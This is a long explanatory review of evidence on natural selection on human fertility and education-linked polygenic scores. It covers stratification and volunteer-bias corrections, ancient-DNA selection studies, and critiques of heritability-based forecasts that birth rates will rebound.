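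Despite this reversal, selection still goes against the education score, as measured by everyone's total number of children. Comparing women who started having children at the same age leaves out the childless and can make unlike women look comparable. For example, a woman with a high education score who had a baby at 19 may have wanted children unusually strongly, or may have had an unplanned pregnancy.

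But the reversal means selection on these scores could weaken quickly. If births before 22 became very rare in Iceland and the rest of the pattern stayed the same, selection against the education score through number of children would disappear. The participants in all these studies were born before the late 1970s, and many grew up when very early births were more common than they are now.

### Genes and schooling move in opposite directions

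While selection acted against variants linked to education, people stayed in school longer. In 1972, England and Wales raised the minimum school-leaving age from 15 to 16. For pupils who would otherwise have left at 15, this added a year of schooling, as much as selection would remove in eight generations at a rate of 1.5 months per generation.

Kong and colleagues estimate that the genetic change in Iceland would lower average IQ by 0.3 points per decade if nothing else changed. But in a meta-analysis they cite, scores rose by 3 points per decade between 1932 and 1978. Most researchers attribute this rise, known as the Flynn effect, to changes in people's environment. Smoking and age at first birth in the United States also moved against their genetic trends, as Hugh-Jones and Edwards point out, though asthma and reported depression moved with theirs.

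The environment can also change how much the variants matter. Conley and Domingue found that an education score one standard deviation higher went with more than half a year of extra schooling for Americans born in 1919, but a third less for those born in 1955. Kári Stefánsson, the senior researcher on the Icelandic study, said in a statement quoted by ZME Science that "we control the environment in which these genetic factors play out".

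Selection on the education score also barely raises birth rates. The Icelandic slopes imply that the score falls by about 0.025 standard deviations per generation. Each additional standard deviation is associated with about 0.07 fewer children, so average family size would rise by 0.0017 children per generation. Correcting both figures for noise multiplies the result by eight, to 0.014. At that rate, average family size would take about seven generations to rise by 0.1 children.

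### Is selection favouring a stronger wish for children?

These results are good evidence that, during the twentieth century, selection favoured genetic variants linked to having children early and to less schooling. They are much weaker evidence about whether selection favoured variants linked to wanting children.

Neither the British study nor the later American one looked for it directly. The 33 British scores do not include one for number of children. In the American study, Hugh-Jones and Edwards had such a score but left it out.

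Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui considered whether their scores might be linked to fertility through how much people want children. They rejected this explanation because selection was weaker among people with high incomes and more education, whereas in their model a stronger wish for children should make more difference to people with high earning power. This argument is reasonable for the scores they studied, if the model is right, but it doesn't cover variants that affect the wish for children without affecting schooling, health or personality.

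They also tested whether risk-taking could explain the results, for example because risk-takers have more unplanned pregnancies. Adjusting for people's attitude to risk reduced the slopes by only 2 per cent. They measured this attitude with a single yes-or-no question, though the answers did predict how many children people had.

Researchers could run a DNA version of the twin test proposed earlier. They would do a GWAS of how many children young adults want, then check whether the resulting polygenic score predicts completed family size in people born later.

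### How people interpret the results

Some writers regard selection against education scores as a decline. In *The Bell Curve* (1994), the psychologist Richard Herrnstein and the policy scholar Charles Murray warned that less able Americans were having more children, creating "dysgenic pressures", meaning genetic change they considered harmful. They had no DNA data. Conley and Domingue later tested three of the book's claims, including that the genetic link with fertility was growing, and mostly found no support for them.

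Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui describe a split between "biocosmic pessimism" and a more relaxed view that environmental improvements outweigh the genetic change. They note that many people would prefer more education and less disease, while selection favors the opposite. They think it is probably too early to say whether this will noticeably change population averages.

They are more concerned about inequality. Selection against the education score is strongest in poor households, so it widens the genetic gap between rich and poor. They estimate that the correlation between children's education scores and household income is 0.163, and would be 0.141 if every household had the same number of children.

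The genetic variants that selection favours depend on the society, and fitness does not measure a person's worth or ability. In England between the sixteenth and twentieth centuries, the wealthiest men left nearly twice as many children as the poorest, according to a study of about 15,000 wills cited in *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences* (2025). After industrialisation, higher incomes became associated with smaller families in much of the world.

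The results also don't show that intelligence itself makes people have fewer children. In American and British surveys, people with higher test scores have slightly smaller families. But *Intelligence and fertility* (Dolan 2026) reports that the link shrinks or reverses when researchers wait until people have finished having children and compare brothers. Differences between families, such as income and upbringing, may therefore explain much of the link in men.

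The scores also can't settle arguments about genetic differences between ethnic groups. They are built from GWAS that mostly used people of European ancestry, and they predict less well in other groups. Conley and Domingue therefore did not test the book's claims about race. Hugh-Jones and Edwards had DNA data for 2,319 black Americans. In this group, scores that correlated with more schooling also correlated with fewer children, but the results for the generations before and after were too uncertain to show whether the pattern lasted.

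## Checking for ancestry differences and volunteer bias

The genetic evidence for selection consists of very small associations. Differences in where people's ancestors lived, or in who volunteers for research, can produce associations at least as large.

### How two regions create a false link

A hypothetical country has 1,000 adults in the north and 1,000 in the south. For historical reasons, 60 per cent of northerners carry a genetic variant, compared with 40 per cent of southerners. The variant has no effect, but northerners have more children because housing is cheaper in the north.

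| | Carriers | Their average number of children | Non-carriers | Their average number of children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 600 | 2.2 | 400 | 2.2 |
| South | 400 | 1.8 | 600 | 1.8 |
| Whole country | 1,000 | 2.04 | 1,000 | 1.96 |

Within each region, carriers and non-carriers have the same number of children. In the country as a whole, carriers have 0.08 more, a larger difference than two copies of any variant in Mathieson and colleagues' scan would make. Geneticists call this problem population stratification.

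The variant becomes more common, like the red-hair variants in the earlier example. Northerners have 1,100 of the 2,000 children in the next generation, so the share of carriers rises from 50 to 51 per cent. But this doesn't show that the variant makes people have more children.

Ancestry differences within a country are usually much smaller than in this example. The false effect here is the difference in carrier frequency multiplied by the difference in family size (0.2 × 0.4). If the frequencies differed by one percentage point, it would be only 0.004 children. That is too small to notice in a single variant, but a polygenic score adds up the estimated effects of thousands of variants. The errors all favour variants that are more common in the north, so they accumulate instead of cancelling out.

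Stratification can also inflate SNP heritability, because two northerners share slightly more DNA than average and also the same cheap housing.

### What the usual corrections miss

Most studies correct for ancestry with principal components, which are scales that summarise the main ways the genomes in a sample differ. In Europe, the first few roughly follow geography. Researchers add each person's position on these scales to the regression, which then compares people of similar ancestry. In the example, one component would separate north from south, and the false effect would disappear.

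Components can miss subtle ancestry differences, especially in small samples. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui corrected their British scores with 100 components, whereas many analyses use ten.

LD score regression estimates how much confounding remains. "LD" stands for linkage disequilibrium, the tendency of neighbouring variants to be inherited together, and a variant's LD score measures how strongly it is correlated with its neighbours. If thousands of variants influence a trait, a variant with many correlated neighbours will pick up more of their effects. Ancestry differences, in theory, affect all variants equally. The expected strength of a variant's association is therefore

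χ² = 1 + Na + (Nh²/M) × LD score

where χ² is the test statistic, N the number of people, M the number of variants, h² the SNP heritability and a the contribution of confounding. Researchers fit a line through the results for all variants. Its intercept, 1 + Na, would be 1 without confounding. If the average χ² is 1.5 and the intercept is 1.05, confounding explains about a tenth of the excess over 1.

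The theory is not quite right. *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank* (Berg, Harpak and colleagues, 2019) found that variants with high LD scores also differ more in frequency between British and Tuscan people. This is probably because when selection removes a harmful mutation, it also removes the surrounding DNA, which makes the frequencies of nearby variants drift faster. Some confounding therefore ends up in the slope of the line, where it looks like a real genetic effect.

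Comparing siblings is a more thorough solution. Chance decides which half of each parent's variants a child inherits, so siblings have the same ancestry but differ genetically at random. *Overcoming attenuation bias in regressions using polygenic indices* (2023) points out that a child's genes are random only after accounting for the parents' genes. In the example, northern women who carry the variant and their sisters who don't would both average 2.2 children.

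Sibling studies have smaller samples, so their estimates are noisier, and they leave out only children, who are common where birth rates are low. If siblings copy each other's family size, their family sizes differ less, which shrinks the estimated effect of the variant.

### The height case

Height was once the clearest example of recent selection on a trait that many genes influence. Starting in 2012, several studies reported that alleles associated with tallness were more common in northern than in southern Europe, and that the difference was too large for random drift to explain. Another study reported that these alleles had been spreading in Britain for about 2,000 years. Most of this work relied on effect estimates from GIANT, a consortium that combined 79 GWAS totaling 253,288 participants.

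Two teams repeated the analyses with effect estimates from about 337,000 people of British ancestry in UK Biobank. Berg and colleagues no longer found a north-south gradient in height scores. In *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification*, Sohail, Maier and colleagues (2019) compared the differences in scores between European populations with those expected from drift. Their statistic fell from 1,100 with the GIANT estimates to 64 with the UK Biobank estimates. With estimates from siblings, the evidence of selection disappeared.

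GIANT's estimates for individual variants were mostly accurate and had a genetic correlation of 0.94 with those from UK Biobank. But they slightly overestimated the effects of alleles that are more common in Britain than in Tuscany, probably because many of GIANT's component studies were too small to correct fully for ancestry. These small errors added up across hundreds of variants and made northerners look genetically taller than they are.

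The evidence from within Britain had a related flaw. When an allele has spread quickly, few new mutations have had time to arise near its copies, so researchers looked for alleles with few very rare variants nearby. But northern Europeans are less genetically diverse and have fewer such variants anyway, so alleles common in the north looked as if they had spread recently. GIANT had wrongly linked many of the same alleles to greater height.

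Researchers had seemed to rule out stratification by repeating the work with about 17,500 pairs of siblings. In November 2018, the team that had produced the sibling data confirmed that a software bug had left ancestry effects in them. One visible clue had been that the older allele was associated with being taller at 1,201 of the 1,642 variants that Berg and colleagues selected from these data. In the corrected data, the split was almost even.

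Berg and colleagues also ran the British analysis without correcting for ancestry and still found no sign of selection. This suggests that UK Biobank gave better results mainly because its British participants have similar ancestry, not because the statistical correction was better.

A small signal remained even with effect estimates from siblings. Among the variants most strongly associated with height, the alleles for being taller seemed to have spread recently in Britain. Sohail and colleagues were cautious about this result because UK Biobank may have some stratification of its own.

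Studies of selection on fertility are less vulnerable to this error because they compare people within one country instead of average scores across Europe. But their education scores come from GWAS that pool many cohorts, as GIANT did.

### Which claims of recent selection survived

Ancient DNA provides a more direct test, because it shows how common an allele was at different times, but migration also changes these frequencies. According to Gao, ancient DNA confirmed selection near several genes for diet, pigmentation and immunity, but showed that apparent selection at the *FADS* genes in Native Americans was largely an artefact of selection in European and Asian populations. Other teams failed to replicate a study of about 200 genomes that had reported selection on immune genes during the Black Death.

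The largest study so far is by Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*. It covers 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. For each variant, the researchers fitted the model

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + st + g

where p is the allele's frequency in the population a person belonged to, t is the time when that person lived, α is a constant, and s is the strength of selection. The term g allows for the fact that related people have similar genes, which accounts for migration and drift. If the model predicts frequencies significantly better with s than without it, the allele has probably been under selection.

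The researchers found 479 places in the genome with a probability of selection above 99 per cent. Of 38 that earlier studies had reported, 20 failed the test, mostly because those studies had not fully corrected for population mixture. For the height score, the change over time was no longer significant after this correction, as the probability of such a result by chance alone rose from 10⁻¹⁵⁸ to 0.21.

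Selection also changed direction. A variant of the *TYK2* gene that greatly raises tuberculosis risk increased from almost nothing to about 9 per cent of copies of the gene between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago. It then fell to about 3 per cent, perhaps because different diseases had become common. Such reversals are a reason not to project today's selection on fertility far into the future.

The most contentious results concern behaviour. Over ten millennia, the average score for years of schooling rose by 0.63 standard deviations and the score for intelligence tests by 0.74. These findings rest on tiny shifts at hundreds of variants, the kind of evidence that failed for height. Akbari and colleagues defended the schooling result by repeating it with effect estimates from East Asians, whose ancestry patterns are unrelated to those of ancient Europe. The result held up clearly with those estimates,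 but only weakly with family-based ones, with p-values of 0.015 to 0.029.

Even if the increase is real, nobody knows what selection was acting on. Most of it happened more than 2,000 years ago, when hardly anyone went to school, and the variants involved overlap heavily with those that lower the risk of diabetes. The increase was also slow, averaging 0.002 standard deviations per generation. In twentieth-century Iceland, the education score fell more than ten times as fast. The two scores are not strictly comparable, but at the Icelandic rate selection would undo the whole prehistoric increase in about 25 generations.

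The total of 479 is also open to question. The raw test statistics were 4.75 times larger than expected by chance, so the researchers had to choose their own significance threshold. They set it at the point beyond which stronger evidence of selection no longer made a variant more likely to appear in modern GWAS. This is reasonable, and simulations supported it, but it separates real cases from false ones only indirectly. *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* (Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson, 2026) found only 31 significant cases among 7,244 people from five regions of the world. Its smaller samples and different methods could explain much of the difference.

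### Who volunteers

UK Biobank invited 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69, and 5.5 per cent took part. In *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2024) compared the volunteers with census data and found that they differ markedly from the people who were invited.

| | Eligible population (%) | UK Biobank (%) |
|---|---|---|
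| In poor health | 9.3 | 4.4 |
| University degree or equivalent | 27.8 | 33.6 |
| Home owner | 73.6 | 89.9 |
| Unemployed | 3.3 | 1.6 |

Taking part in a study is itself partly heritable. One sign is that sex appears to be heritable through chromosomes other than X and Y in UK Biobank and in data from the testing company 23andMe. *Correcting for volunteer bias in GWAS increases SNP effect sizes* (2025) explains that no known biological mechanism could cause this, but it would happen if different variants encourage men and women to volunteer. The effect is absent from studies that people join more passively. *Genetic predictors of participation in optional components of UK Biobank* (2021) also found variants associated with taking part in optional parts of the project.

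Researchers can't compare volunteers' DNA with that of people who refused to give any. *Studying the genetics of participation using footprints left on the ascertained genotypes* (2023) instead uses 16,668 sibling pairs and 4,427 parent-child pairs in which both relatives took part. If an allele makes people more likely to volunteer, it should be especially common in the stretches of DNA that two participating relatives share.

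Volunteering can create an association that doesn't exist in the population. For example, a variant with no connection to family size can appear linked to it among volunteers if carriers and parents of large families are both less likely to volunteer.

| Group | Population | Share who volunteer | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-carriers, small family | 25,000 | 8% | 2,000 |
| Non-carriers, large family | 25,000 | 6% | 1,500 |
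| Carriers, small family | 25,000 | 6% | 1,500 |
| Carriers, large family | 25,000 | 4% | 1,000 |

In the population, half of carriers and half of non-carriers have large families. Among volunteers, 43 per cent of non-carriers (1,500 of 3,500) and 40 per cent of carriers (1,000 of 2,500) do, so the variant appears to reduce family size. If the variant slightly increased family size, the same pattern of volunteering could hide the effect.

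Researchers can correct this bias by weighting each volunteer by one divided by their probability of volunteering. In the example, each carrier with a large family counts as 25 people and each non-carrier with a small family as 12.5, which restores the original groups. Van Alten and colleagues estimated these probabilities from characteristics recorded in both UK Biobank and the census, such as age, education, health and housing. Their weights removed an average of 87 per cent of the bias from a set of associations they could check against the census. Adding the same characteristics to a regression as controls doesn't work, because it leaves the sample just as unrepresentative.

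Weighting makes estimates less precise. Van Alten and colleagues calculate that UK Biobank's 491,000 usable participants provide about as much information as a representative sample of 157,000.

When Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui applied weights of this kind, their estimates of selection rose by 48 per cent on average. This makes sense because UK Biobank under-represents poorer and less educated people, among whom selection in Britain is strongest. Weighting did not change the direction of their main results, so volunteer bias seems to have hidden part of the selection rather than created it.

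The weights don't account for how many children people have had. If parents of large families are less willing to volunteer than other people of the same age, education and health, some bias remains. Van Alten and colleagues tested a similar situation by measuring an association between two variables they had left out of the weighting model. The weights still removed about 69 per cent of the bias.

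Volunteer bias also affects the GWAS that researchers use to build their scores. *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses* (2023) reports that weighting mostly changed the size of genetic effects, not their direction. Effects on education became smaller, while effects on depression and anxiety became larger.

### Parents' genes and the choice of partner

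A variant can be associated with schooling without affecting the student who carries it. Parents who carry variants linked to education may read more to their children or earn more, and they pass on half of those variants. Geneticists call the influence of a person's own genes a direct effect and the influence of relatives' genes an indirect effect. *Evaluating indirect genetic effects of siblings using singletons* (2022) cites a meta-analysis in which parents' indirect effects on education are about half as large as direct effects, and estimates that one sibling's indirect effect is about a tenth of the total association.

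Choice of partner is another source of confounding. Educated people tend to marry each other, a pattern called assortative mating, so children often inherit variants linked to education from both parents, and a GWAS attributes some of the effects of the other variants to each one. *Family genetic designs in MoBa provide insights into health and functioning* (2026) notes that estimates of indirect effects also capture assortative mating and stratification. *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences* attributes about half of what education scores predict to assortative mating and the concentration of wealth in certain families.

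Sibling comparisons remove most of these influences, because brothers and sisters have the same parents. *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects* (Howe, Nivard and colleagues, 2022) found that estimated effects of variants on number of children, age at first birth and education were all smaller in comparisons of siblings than in comparisons of unrelated people. Ordinary GWAS therefore overstate how much people's own genes affect when they have children and how many they have.

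The finding that education scores are falling still stands, but this makes the consequences harder to predict. Parents' indirect effects are real effects of genes, so a genetic change in one generation would also change the homes in which the next grows up. Stratification has no such effect, so a forecast that treats the whole association as genetic will exaggerate the change in the trait.

### People missing from the data

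Gao notes that studies of completed family size miss selection through early death. Deaths after childbearing can also bias the results. If people with a certain variant have large families and die at 50, a study of 65-year-olds will underestimate the variant's reproductive success.

Emigration can look like selection when researchers compare people born in different years. Suppose an extra 2 per cent of a cohort move abroad, and their education scores are half a standard deviation above average. The average score among those who stay then falls by 0.01 standard deviations, the same drop that selection was expected to cause in Iceland over a decade. Several scores in UK Biobank changed by about 0.05 standard deviations over 30 years of births, and Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui list selection, emigration and volunteer bias as possible causes.

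Most participants in these studies have European ancestry. The genetic associations with education seem to carry over well to East Asia, where results from a GWAS of South Koreans and Taiwanese had a correlation of 0.87 with European results. The associations with family size, which vary more even among Western countries, may not carry over well.

### Checks for a new claim

Anyone who reports ongoing selection on human fertility should be able to answer these questions.

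1. Does the association keep its direction when researchers compare siblings, even if it becomes smaller?
2. Does it hold when the effect estimates come from a population with unrelated ancestry?
3. How much does the result change when researchers weight the sample to match a census, and do the weights take account of number of children?
4. Does the same method find selection where there should be none, for example on variants chosen at random?
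5. Does the predicted genetic change match the change between birth cohorts, after allowing for deaths and emigration?
6. Does the result recur in another country and another generation?

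## Calculating how fast genes alone could raise birth rates

Selection on family size could be real but too slow to matter. The economists Jason Collins and Lionel Page estimated how much it might add to birth rates by 2100. They replaced one equation in the United Nations' projection model, so the difference between their forecast and the UN's is the effect of inheritance under their assumptions.

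### The equation they replaced

The UN model has three phases. Fertility is high in the first, which every country has now left. In the second it falls, along a curve fitted to each country. In the third the fall is over, and fertility fluctuates around a long-term average:

f(next) − μ = ρ(f − μ) + ε

Here f is the total fertility rate in one five-year period and f(next) is the rate in the following one. μ is the country's long-term average, ρ is the share of the gap between f and μ that remains after five years, and ε is random variation. If μ is 1.8 and ρ is 0.9, a country at 1.4 should reach 1.44 after five years and about 1.73 after 85, and its expected rate never rises above 1.8.

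Collins and Page kept the phase of falling fertility as it was. For the third phase they substituted the breeder's equation:

f(next) − f = (h²/g)(θ − f) + ε

The heritability of family size is h², and θ is the average family size when each family is counted once per child. The selection differential is therefore θ − f. Because the model moves in five-year steps, Collins and Page divide the response by g, the number of steps in a generation. They set g at 6, for a 30-year generation, and h² at 0.3, the middle of the range they took from earlier studies.

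### Why the answer is always 0.05

To calculate θ, they needed to know how family sizes vary. They assumed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that arises when events happen independently at a constant average rate. With a mean of 1.4 children, 25 per cent of women would have no children, 35 per cent one, 24 per cent two and 17 per cent three or more.

As with the Koło teachers, θ exceeds f by the variance divided by the mean. In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, so

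θ = f + f/f = f + 1

The average child comes from a family one child larger than the average woman's. This is true whether women average one child or six. The selection differential is always 1, and the equation shrinks to

f(next) = f + 0.3/6 = f + 0.05

Apart from random variation, the genetic part of the model adds 0.05 children every five years, or 0.3 per generation. The increase is the same for a country with a fertility rate of 0.8 as for one with a rate of 2.5, and it never slows down.

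There are 17 steps between 2010–15 and 2095–2100, which add up to 0.85 children. The median forecasts were as follows.

| | UN model | With heritability |
|---|---|---|
| World fertility, 2095–2100 | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| Europe | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| North America | 1.85 | 2.67 |
| World population in 2100 | 11.3 billion | 12.4 billion |

Subtracting 0.85 from the forecasts for Europe and North America leaves 1.61 and 1.82, close to their 2010–15 rates, so each forecast is little more than the starting rate plus 0.05 per step. World fertility rises less because many countries, especially in Africa, spend decades in the phase that Collins and Page left unchanged. The economist Robin Hanson notes in Overcoming Bias' *How Long Will Population Fall?* that world fertility starts to rise again only around 2060 in their projection.

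Collins and Page put the chance that world population stabilises this century at less than 5 per cent. In their model, Europe has about 800 million people in 2100, compared with 660 million in the UN model. It has 2.0 people of working age for each person over 65, compared with the UN's 1.7 and 3.5 when they wrote. The ratio of working-age people to all dependants, including children, is 1.0 in both models, because the extra births add children as well as workers.

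### How much depends on heritability

With the other assumptions unchanged, the gain is proportional to heritability.

| Heritability | Extra children per woman after 85 years | Years to climb from 1.4 to 2.1 | Years to climb from 0.8 to 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 210 | 390 |
| 0.2 | 0.57 | 105 | 195 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 70 | 130 |
| 0.4 | 1.13 | 53 | 98 |

These times are longer when women give birth later. If generations lasted 33.8 years, the average age at which South Korean women give birth, the 70 years would become 79.

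A heritability of 0.3 is possible but probably high. Doubling the parent-child correlation gave 0.4 from Murphy's average and 0.16 from Caplan's American data, and both figures include the effects of upbringing. If only women's genes mattered, a heritability of 0.3 among women would add just 0.15 children per generation.

### How much depends on the spread of family sizes

A Poisson distribution is an odd choice here because it describes how family sizes would vary by chance alone if every woman had the same expected number of children. Heritability would then be zero, as Murphy and Wang point out about a model of their own. For genes to explain 30 per cent of a Poisson-sized variance, chance must cause less variation in family size than it does in a true Poisson process. That is plausible, since couples who have the two children they wanted usually stop.

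The Institute for Family Studies' *Will Evolution Undo the Demographic Transition?* calls it unfortunate that Collins and Page didn't use actual family sizes, but cites research showing that the Poisson pattern fits well. Samples from earlier in this report provide a check. The last two columns of the table use a heritability of 0.3.

| Sample | Variance divided by mean | Gain per generation | Years to climb from 1.4 to 2.1 |
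|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers in Koło | 0.27 | 0.08 | 258 |
| British twins | 0.69 | 0.21 | 101 |
| UK Biobank | 0.80 | 0.24 | 88 |
| Poisson assumption | 1.00 | 0.30 | 70 |
| Framingham women | 1.06 | 0.32 | 66 |

The assumption is reasonable for broad samples but badly wrong for a group in which nearly everyone has two or three children. At low birth rates the differences could be larger still. Suppose 60 per cent of women have one child and 40 per cent have two. The mean is 1.4 and rises by 0.05 per generation, so reaching replacement takes about 400 years. If instead 50 per cent have no children, 10 per cent have two and 40 per cent have three, the mean is again 1.4, but it rises by 0.44 per generation and reaches replacement in 48 years. Widespread childlessness therefore speeds up selection, provided that heritability stays the same.

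According to *An alternative to the breeder's and Lande's equations* (2013), the breeder's equation also assumes that genetic and environmental influences follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Numbers of children can't be negative, and they cluster at zero, one and two, so the equation is only an approximation for fertility. The error may grow when researchers apply it over many generations.

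### What happens if the genes' effects change

Collins and Page's forecast covers almost three generations, and it holds only if the same genetic variants keep raising family size throughout. A simple extension of the forecast shows how much this assumption matters.

Let r be the genetic correlation between family size in one generation and in the next. If selection would add 0.3 children under the parents' conditions, it adds 0.3r under their children's. The grandchildren gain 0.3r² from this round of selection and 0.3r from the next. If r stays the same and the correlation keeps shrinking at this rate, the total approaches

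0.3(r + r² + r³ + …) = 0.3r / (1 − r)

| Genetic correlation between one generation and the next | Gain after three generations | Most that selection could ever add |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.90 | No limit |
| 0.8 | 0.59 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Unless the correlation (r) is perfect, the gain has a ceiling, because old gains eventually fade as fast as selection adds new ones. A population at 1.4 children per woman can pass 2.1 only if r is above 0.7. With a heritability of 0.1, r must be above 0.875.

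The data don't show which row of the table applies. Tropf, Verweij and colleagues estimated a correlation of 1.00 between people born before and after the postponement of births began, but the true value could have been as low as about 0.3. In the Danish twin estimates, heritability dropped from over 50 to under 10 per cent across about ten birth years, which is a reason to doubt that the correlation stays near 1.

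With a heritability of 0.2, the spread of family sizes in UK Biobank and an r of 0.8, selection would raise fertility by about 0.3 children in three generations, a third of the 0.9 that Collins and Page's equation gives. That would be enough to affect population size, but not to bring most rich countries back to replacement level.

### Earlier forecasts of a rebound

Fisher calculated in 1930 that if 3 per cent of a population has twice as many children as the rest and passes the tendency on perfectly, the two groups will be about equal in size after five generations, since 3 doubled five times is 96.

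Murphy and Wang ran a computer simulation that started with 10,000 people and applied monthly chances of birth, marriage and death, based on England and Wales, from 1750 to 2050. Each woman had a personal multiplier that raised or lowered her chance of giving birth. From 1880 onwards, a daughter either inherited her mother's multiplier or was assigned a new one at random, and the same rule applied to the tendency to marry.

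Fertility in 2000–49 averaged 1.32 with no inheritance, 1.86 when half the daughters took after their mothers, and 3.24 when all of them did. By 2050, the population in the half-inherited case was about 2.5 times as large as with no inheritance.

Most of the gain in the half-inherited case came early. The average multiplier was 26 per cent above its starting value in 1900–49, 28 per cent in 1950–99 and 32 per cent in 2000–49. It levelled off because daughters who didn't take after their mothers drew from the original distribution, which cancelled their families' earlier gains. Under the breeder's equation, children fall back only towards the current average, so gains accumulate. This better describes many genes with small, steady effects. The simulation resembles the case in which r is below 1.

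Murphy and Wang say that their scenarios are not meant to be realistic, and 1.86 would be a poor forecast. The birth rates they used up to 1990 come from real records and already include the effect of any selection since 1880, so adding inheritance counts that effect twice. On the other hand, their half-inherited scenario produced a mother-daughter correlation of about 0.13, lower than the 0.2 typical of real populations.

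*Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* (Collins and Richards, 2012) made the boldest prediction, proposing that a recent recovery in developed countries' fertility was the start of a broad rise to above replacement. Fertility in these countries had fallen from 2.81 children per woman in 1950–55 to 1.56 in 1995–2000, then recovered to 1.66 in 2005–10. The paper used three models to support its prediction.

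One of these models is nearly the same as Collins and Page's, but it limits families to ten children and uses a binomial distribution. The selection differential is then 1 − f/10, where f is mean fertility, so the gain shrinks as families grow. Starting at 1.8 with a heritability of 0.2, fertility rises to 1.96 and then 2.12, passing replacement in two generations. The time needed depends heavily on the starting point, and from South Korea's 0.8 the same model takes eight generations.

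Their other two models use a single gene. In the first, a shock halves fertility from 3.6 to 1.8 children per woman but does not affect women with a protective genetic type. If 1 per cent of the population is protected at first, fertility takes seven generations to pass replacement when one copy of the gene is enough for protection, and 19 when a woman needs two. In the second, a fifth of women average 3.9 children and the rest 1.3, and each child inherits the fertility type of one parent. Fertility passes replacement within 30 years.

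No known gene has nearly so large an effect. The two types of women differ by 2.6 children, while two copies of the strongest variant in Mathieson and colleagues' scan add about 0.05 children. These models show how fast a large, perfectly inherited difference would spread, but family size depends on many small differences that are imperfectly inherited.

Burger and DeLong (2016) argue more generally in *What if fertility decline isn't permanent?* that it is highly suspect to assume fertility decline is irreversible, because demographic traits are partly genetic and respond to social and ecological conditions. But those conditions can lower birth rates as well as raise them.

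### What birth rates have done since

Fertility in developed countries rose by 0.10 children per woman in ten years, a recovery that encouraged Collins and Richards. Selection that added 0.05 every five years would produce exactly this increase. But the total fertility rate also rises when women stop postponing births, and later fertility trends fit that explanation better.

Singapore's fertility rate was 1.24 in 2015. A rise of 0.05 every five years would have brought it to 1.34 by 2025, but it fell to 0.87, according to Aris. Collins and Page's projection starts at about 1.8 for North America and implies a rate above 1.9 by now, but the rate in the United States is 1.6. *Replacement Fertility* (2024) reports that South Korea's rate fell from 0.92 in 2019 to 0.72 in 2023 and that Spain's was 1.16 in 2022. South Korea's rate has since risen to 0.80, which is still below its 2019 level.

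Other countries have low fertility too. MUFG's *Startling Math of TFR* (2026) lists UN estimates of 2026 total fertility rates for the world's 20 largest economies. Only one is above 2.1 children per woman, half are below 1.5, and the lowest is 0.76.

World fertility has also fallen faster than expected. Collins and Page started from 2.52 births per woman in 2010–15 and forecast 2.21 for the end of the century, but the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) already puts the rate at 2.25. Most of this fall took place in countries where Collins and Page's model did not yet include selection, so it counts against the UN's older projections as much as against theirs.

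The population forecasts have also diverged. The United Nations (2024) now expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and 10.2 billion in 2100, which is 2.2 billion below Collins and Page's figure. ThePrint's *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates* reports that the UN puts the chance of a peak this century at 80 per cent, up from 30 per cent a decade earlier. 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026) reports that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak of 9 billion in 2056.

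Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick also challenge the idea of a third phase in which fertility settles down. They separated the global trend since 1950 from the trends specific to 236 countries. According to the abstract quoted by Marginal Revolution, 219 of the country trends are negative and none is levelling off. The UN's equation and Collins and Page's both assume that fertility does settle down.

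### Is selection one force among several?

Collins and Page allowed for this outcome, writing that new technologies, lifestyles or economic changes could delay the rise in fertility and that their forecast was not definitive. In a reply on Overcoming Bias, one of the two called it a fair question whether fertility would return to replacement, and said the paper's point was that projections should include heritability as a force acting against decline.

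This defence is sound as a claim about direction. A fall of 0.37 children in Singapore doesn't show that selection added nothing, because the fall might have been 0.47 without it. But accepting the defence means giving up much of the paper's headline conclusion. If other forces can outweigh selection, heritability alone doesn't make stabilisation unlikely. The chance came out below 5 per cent partly because the model left out new shocks, the most important source of uncertainty.

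The omission matters because the environment has been changing for as long as there are records. In *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) object that Collins and Page's equation makes fertility rise continually after the initial decline, contrary to half a century of experience in developed countries. They also point out that the equation has no term for how many children people want.

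Fisher's balance, as Grafen recovered it, sets the gain from selection against the deterioration of the environment. Collins and Page included the gain but set the deterioration to zero. Collins and Richards' figures show how large the omitted term is. In developed countries, selection at Collins and Page's rate would have added 0.55 children per woman over the eleven five-year steps from 1950–55 to 2005–10. Fertility fell by 1.15, so everything else must then have lowered it by 1.70, about three times as much as selection would have added.

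They argue that a heritability below one partly explains low-fertility norms, because children's family sizes move back towards the national average. This could explain a stable norm, but not one that keeps falling.

The reply on Overcoming Bias also argues that those who expect culture to keep birth rates low must explain how it can offset a genetic effect that accumulates. This is a good argument over several centuries. If the same genes stay favoured, the environment has to lower fertility by another 0.3 children every generation to cancel the genetic gain, and fertility can't fall below zero. The argument is much weaker for the period to 2100, and it fails if the favoured genes keep changing.

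When the environment will stop pushing births down can only be guessed. In *Fertility is going to go up*, Collins (2013) suspected that most of the shocks had already had their effect in rich countries: higher incomes, effective contraception, and women's freedom to choose. Collins and Page added that child mortality there was close to zero and that women worked almost as much as men, so any new shock would have to take a different form. But fertility in Singapore, which was already rich and had good access to contraception in 2015, has fallen by 30 per cent since then.

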